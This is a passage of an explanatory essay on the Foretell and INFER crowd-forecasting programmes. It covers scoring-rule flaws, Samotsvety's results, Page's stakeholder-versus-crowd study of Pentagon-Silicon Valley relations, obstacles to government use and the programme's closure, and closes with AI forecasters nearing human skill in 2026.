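The reply raises a question about ACE's results, because a faulty scoring rule can reward pushing probabilities towards the extremes, which was one of the winning team's techniques. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, a forecaster improves their expected score by about 11 percent by reporting 75 percent instead of their true estimate of 60 percent. They guess that the overall effect on the tournament was small, and the Good Judgment Project's lead was too large for the effect to explain.

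Sempere and Lawsen proposed dividing a forecaster's total score on a question by the number of days the question was *scheduled* to be open. A question that ended a tenth of the way through would then count for a tenth as much, and forecasters would again do best by reporting what they believed. But people who correctly foresee an early event get fewer points than they expect. Metaculus, another public forecasting site, already used this method and had to explain it to puzzled users.

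A change Foretell made in August 2021 should have had a similar effect on some questions. In the "rolling risk" format, described in *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), people forecast the chance of an event during a fixed period, such as the six months starting next month. The site scored each month's forecasts separately, so an early event no longer gave the first forecasts extra weight. Foretell planned to use its new formats for nearly all the questions in its issue campaigns. Foretell's stated reason for the change was instead that a 10 percent risk over three months and one over two weeks are hard to compare or average.

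Older formats remained available, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative still used relative Brier scores in 2024. By then it let forecasters quit a question and stop being scored on it, which INFER had not allowed in 2022. The initiative's FAQ lists no correction for early resolution.

### Keeping secrets and choosing questions

Even a proper scoring rule can discourage cooperation when it is used to rank forecasters against each other. A forecaster who finds a useful document loses part of the advantage it gives by sharing it. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16 percent or fewer of the questions they forecast.

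Roesch agreed that Cultivate's scoring discouraged people from sharing information. He thought deception was less of a risk, because everyone could see everyone else's probabilities. Someone who wrote a misleading rationale would still have to enter an honest probability beside it or risk a bad score. The pros still wrote 10,000 rationales, perhaps because a sense of community, or the prospect of staying in the programme, outweighed the incentive to keep quiet. INFER's monthly payments probably also helped, since they rewarded time spent forecasting rather than rank.

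Roesch argued that relative scores encourage people to forecast on questions where the crowd is most wrong, which is where Cultivate wants them. But some important questions offer almost no reward. Sempere gave the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3 percent and a forecaster knows the answer is zero, forecasting zero improves their score by only 0.0018, even though the difference could matter enormously to a government.

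Foretell added scores together, so even tiny gains were worth collecting. Sempere and Lawsen argue that someone who knows nothing about a question can benefit by copying the crowd's average, because the average forecast has a lower error than the forecasters do on average. Roesch had said that copying earned nothing. Neither claim is quite right under the formula Schuler and colleagues give, which uses the median. If three people say 90, 90 and 10 percent, someone who copies their average of 63 percent does worse than the median forecaster if the event happens and better if it doesn't.

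Roesch was replying to the 2020 post, before the proof about early resolution appeared. He conceded that the incentives were imperfect in some cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all was "a much, much bigger problem".

### Samotsvety

Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland called their team Samotsvety, after a Soviet band. The team won both Foretell seasons. The table compares the figures on Samotsvety's current track-record page with those on a page from 2022. The 2021 scores probably changed as more of that season's questions resolved.

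| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | 14.7 |
| 2021, older page | −2.43 | −1.039 | 2.3 |
| 2021, current page | −3.259 | −0.889 | 3.7 |

The blogger Scott Alexander helped make the team famous. He wrote, in a passage that Samotsvety reproduces on its home page, that it had won by an "absolutely obscene margin", and he quoted a description of it as "around twice as good as the next-best team". That figure is close to the ratio on the older page, but it does not mean the team was twice as accurate.

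A score of zero means matching the crowd, so a ratio of two scores compares how far each team beat the crowd. Suppose the crowd's Brier score is 0.30 on each of 20 questions, one team averages 0.29 and another averages 0.28. Their total relative scores are −0.2 and −0.4. By ratio, the second team is "twice as good", but its average Brier score is only about 3 percent lower. Ratios are also unreliable when the divisor is near zero. The older page lists the 2021 pros at +0.064, slightly worse than the crowd, while the current page lists them at −0.267. Dividing Samotsvety's score by the first number gives a negative ratio, and dividing it by the second gives about 12.

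Summed scores also reward forecasting on more questions. A person who beats the crowd by 0.05 on 40 questions finishes well ahead of someone who beats it by 0.10 on 10. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay on the similar leaderboards at Good Judgment Open, calls this effect "activity loading".

Average Brier scores are a better guide to accuracy because forecasting on more questions does not automatically improve them. On Good Judgment Open, the three members' averages were 24 to 33 percent lower than the median forecaster's. These figures are approximate, because members could choose their questions and the site's scoring also had flaws. The team finished first two seasons in a row and did well on other sites, so it was almost certainly skilled, but it was not as far ahead of its rivals as "twice as good" implies.

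Several members later worked on forecasting AI. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, with Alexander and others. Hickman and Sam Glover, who also joined Samotsvety, worked with Tetlock on *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues. It used interviews with AI experts and superforecasters to find the questions whose answers would most change people's views on whether AI will cause human extinction.

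## How the forecasts were meant to reach policymakers

An accurate forecast is of little use to an official who doesn't know how to interpret it. If a crowd puts the chance of conflict in the South China Sea at 7 percent, the official still has to work out whether that is higher or lower than they already believed, and what would follow in either case. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) tried to supply that context by asking people involved in a policy debate for their own forecasts, which he could compare with the crowd's.

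He chose the debate about the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, by which he meant American technology companies anywhere that do not depend on defence contracts. In 2015 the Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit to adopt commercial technology faster. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work for the military. By 2021 well-informed people disagreed about how deep the rift was and whether relations were improving.

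### Seventeen stakeholders and a crowd

Page surveyed 17 "stakeholders" from the Pentagon, industry and academia, including people who worked at Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were CSET colleagues who also gave feedback on his report.

He began with interviews about what a better or worse relationship would look like and what might bring it about. From the answers he took two measures of the relationship itself, which were contracts and the Pentagon's access to technical talent. He also took six factors that might affect it:

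- Chinese military aggression
- Chinese technological capabilities
- the strength of the US technology sector
- political polarisation in the United States
- American distrust of the military and government
- protests by Silicon Valley employees

He then chose 19 metrics to stand in for all of these. Some were quite indirect. One of the two metrics for access to talent was the share of Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates whose first job was at a company with a Pentagon contract.

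In the three-part survey, stakeholders said how they expected the relationship to change over the next five years, how a rise or fall in each factor would affect it, and what they expected to happen to each metric. Foretell's crowd forecast the same metrics, and by 4 November 2021 the site had collected more than 2,700 forecasts from 382 people.

For metrics with historical data, the crowd entered exact numbers, while stakeholders chose one of five bands around a projection of the past trend, from "much below trend" to "much above trend". Page averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands, so the stakeholder forecast of $1.9 billion in his report is not a figure that any stakeholder entered.

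### Two kinds of disagreement

Ten stakeholders expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change, and two expected it to get worse. Page combined the last seven into a second group. The ten are called "optimists" here and the seven "sceptics".

An optimist and a sceptic about relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley may differ because they expect different events, which Page calls a forecast disagreement. Most stakeholders (82 percent) thought that more Chinese military aggression would bring the two closer together, so the optimist may simply expect more aggression than the sceptic does. A crowd with a good forecasting record can help to settle such a disagreement.

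They may also expect the same events but disagree about the consequences, which Page calls a factor disagreement. Forecasting the events does not help resolve this kind of disagreement. The clearest case was the technology sector. Four of the ten optimists thought a stronger sector would improve the relationship, and none of the sceptics did. Page reports a p-value of 0.07 for this split, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

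Three forecast disagreements were statistically significant, and on each of them the crowd was closer to the sceptics.

| Metric | Optimists | Sceptics | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual Pentagon contracts with the same companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion* | $1.4 billion |

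*The report's summary table has $1.3 billion.

Page suggested that stakeholders whose forecasts were out of line with other people's should reconsider them, and then reconsider their view of the whole relationship. Even those who distrusted the crowd would have a record of what they had expected, which would make surprises easier to notice.

The three differences explain less than they seem to. The study defines a better relationship partly as one with more contracts, so optimists who forecast more contracts are largely repeating their optimism about the relationship. Stakeholders could not agree whether a stronger technology sector would help, so Page drew no conclusion from the crowd's lower revenue forecast. Of the three, only confidence in the military is a possible cause whose direction of effect most stakeholders agreed on, and the two groups' forecasts of it differed by three percentage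 points.

That metric also seems to have changed during the study. Page and Aiken (2021) published the stakeholders' first results in August, in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* The paper gives an average forecast of 19 percent for distrust of the military and indicates that the survey behind it had only one or two past results. The December report gives 29 percent and uses a poll whose question Gallup has asked since 1975. Page does not explain the switch or say when the stakeholders made the new forecast.

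With 17 people and 19 metrics, luck could have produced some of these results. At a 5 percent threshold, about one of the 19 comparisons would look significant even if the two groups thought alike. Three or more would look significant about 7 percent of the time if the metrics were independent. Page does not mention any correction for this.

The crowd also had newer information. Data released between the survey and November showed that annual fundraising by private US technology companies had jumped 25 percent in a quarter. The crowd expected $239 billion a year by mid-2024, compared with the stakeholders' $183 billion. Page acknowledged that the new data had probably influenced the crowd.

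The crowd was not always more pessimistic. It put the chance of an employee protest against Pentagon work at a big technology company in the next year at 25 percent, while the optimists averaged 38 percent and the sceptics 56, with individual answers ranging from 8 to 95. The crowd also thought China less likely than they did to fire on another country's ship in the South China Sea, which by the stakeholders' own reasoning was bad news for the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley.

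### Who turned out to be right

Page and Aiken had said that Foretell would compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. For the three metrics that divided the stakeholders, the site's question pages show no result:

- **Contracts:** An administrator voided RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) with the note "Lost access to BGOV data". BGOV is Bloomberg Government, the service that supplied the figures.
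- **Confidence in the military:** An administrator also voided RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents with "very little" or "some* (2021), which closed in January 2022, and gave no reason.
- **Revenue:** Forecasting on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021) ended in August 2022, and the page still describes the question as awaiting resolution.

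Readers can check two of the three without the site. In June 2024, according to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*, 27 percent of Americans had "some" confidence in the military and 11 percent had "very little", for a total of 38 percent. That is closer to the 31 percent that the crowd and the sceptics expected than to the optimists' 28 percent. But 31 percent was roughly the level in 2021, so the crowd had in effect predicted no change and missed the whole decline in confidence.

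All the revenue forecasts were too high. In the four quarters to June 2024, Alphabet reported about $328 billion, Amazon $604 billion, Apple $386 billion, Meta (formerly Facebook) $150 billion and Microsoft $245 billion, for a total of about $1.71 trillion. The crowd's forecast of $2.3 trillion was a third too high, and the optimists' $2.6 trillion was half too high. By the time the question closed, the crowd had lowered its forecast to $1.94 trillion, with an 80 percent range of $1.36 trillion to $3.34 trillion. This was much closer, but it came eight months after Page's report.

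The contracts forecast is harder to judge. In a summary published by Brown University, Gonzalez cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2022, an average of more than $5 billion a year. Foretell's measure had shown $878 million for all five companies in the year to March 2021, but it counted only money the Pentagon had formally committed and left out the intelligence agencies. The larger estimate therefore cannot show whether $1.4 billion or $1.9 billion was the better forecast.

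The five-year period in the stakeholders' original question ended in 2026. The survey had defined a better relationship as a greater exchange of information, technology and talent. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google has a new AI contract with the Pentagon and that its employees now appear to have limited power to resist. The contract is some evidence for the optimists' view, though it cannot settle the question by itself.

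The optimists may have been right about the relationship even though their forecasts were further off on both metrics that can be checked. Most stakeholders had also expected growing distrust of the military to damage the relationship, but Google signed after confidence in the military had fallen. A crowd can correct someone's forecast of a factor, but that improves their answer to the larger question only if the factor matters as much as they think.

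### The reluctance of officials

Foretell attracted a little press attention. Axios had an early look at the project's first report in October 2020 and quoted only its authors. The Economist mentioned Foretell in one sentence of its 2021 article on Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's tournament.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how to get governments to use such forecasts. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) draws on the centre's interviews with 25 policy experts and former analysts. Michael Horowitz had been one of Page's 17 stakeholders and had co-written the earlier study of bureaucratic obstacles with Samotin and Friedman.

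Ciocca and colleagues give three main reasons why earlier American programmes stalled. Some programmes advanced the science without a particular user in mind. The programmes' benefits were less tangible than those of a stealth aircraft. New tools often fail to move from the agencies that fund research to the offices that buy finished products, because the buyers want something more mature than the research agencies are willing to fund.

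The interviewees wanted forecasts expressed as percentages, since US intelligence standards allow the word "likely" to mean anything from 55 to 80 percent. They also wanted to know who had made a forecast and on what evidence. They thought analysts who disagreed with the crowd should have to explain why, though they worried that forcing analysts to include crowd forecasts would be too rigid. They favoured putting forecasts into the briefings that officials already read.

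Foretell met some of these requests. It published percentages, and forecasters usually explained their reasoning. But it was a university project and had no dedicated place in the government's briefings.

On average, interviewees put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74 percent. The earliest deadline is 2027, so nobody can score that forecast yet. Perry World House had supported the creation of a new government platform, so it was not a neutral observer. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, paid for the paper and was also funding Foretell's successor.

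### INFER and RAND's claims of impact

Open Philanthropy gave $7,993,780 to ARLIS, the Maryland laboratory behind INFER, a new programme that was supposed to bring the forecasts closer to government. Ciocca and colleagues describe plans for three platforms. The public site opened first. Two more were due later in 2022, for people in civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Those plans seem to have been delayed. When INFER changed its name, RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described the programme as a public site with "the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future". Classified sites would have come closest to what the interviewees wanted, because analysts could have used them alongside their other secret material.

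INFER nevertheless reported that it had an audience in government. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) calls its forecasts "a unique source of information for U.S. Government stakeholders". A year later, RAND gave more detail in a review of the initiative's impact. During 2024 the platform collected 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions, and several research teams put them to work:

- One team studied whether China could build its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. It was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts.
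- Another collected forecasts on how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 election.
- An unnamed US government client asked for forecasts on Syria, the South China Sea, economic crises in South America and Africa, and other risks.

RAND also hired six pro forecasters to work directly with its analysts. This addressed the complaint that forecasts arrive without context, because an analyst could ask the forecasters to explain their reasoning.

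These examples show that researchers used the forecasts, but not that policy changed as a result. Much of the review concerns expected uses. The lithography work "will help inform proposed policy actions", and the Africa team planned to cite forecasts in later commentaries. No public account has turned up of a government decision that changed because of a forecast from Foretell or its successors. Officials rarely credit a decision to one source, and some uses may be secret. Still, a review of the programme's impact was the obvious place to mention such a decision, even in general terms.

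Page's study does reasonably well by Siegel's 2009 standard that learning what people believe can matter as much as accuracy. It got 17 influential people to commit to numbers and uncovered a disagreement about the technology sector that they might otherwise have missed. But Siegel sells forecasting software, so he has a commercial interest in a standard that his customers can meet even when their forecasts are wrong.

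### The closure

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still said that the initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since posted a notice that the programme "has ended and the platform has been shut down", without giving a date or reason.

According to the notice, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales over seven seasons. The archive keeps the leaderboards and the 298 questions that the site scored, out of 409 published. It therefore leaves out voided questions, such as the two from Page's study. The archived page for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2021) shows how the crowd's probabilities changed from day to day, but no individual forecasts. Without those, outsiders cannot use the archive to test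 whether giving more weight to the best forecasters would have been more accurate than the published figures. The notice also does not list the rationales among the things preserved, although officials had asked for reasons, among other things.

RAND has continued to publish on the subject. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the established methods of intelligence analysis, much as Ciocca and colleagues did four years earlier.

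### AI forecasters in 2026

By 2026 officials could get a good probability estimate without a human crowd. BenWilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead of AI systems in a spring tournament on Metaculus.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, a test whose questions have no known answers when forecasts are submitted. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that "level" here means statistically indistinguishable, so a small gap could remain. On 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer competition, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human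 forecasters.
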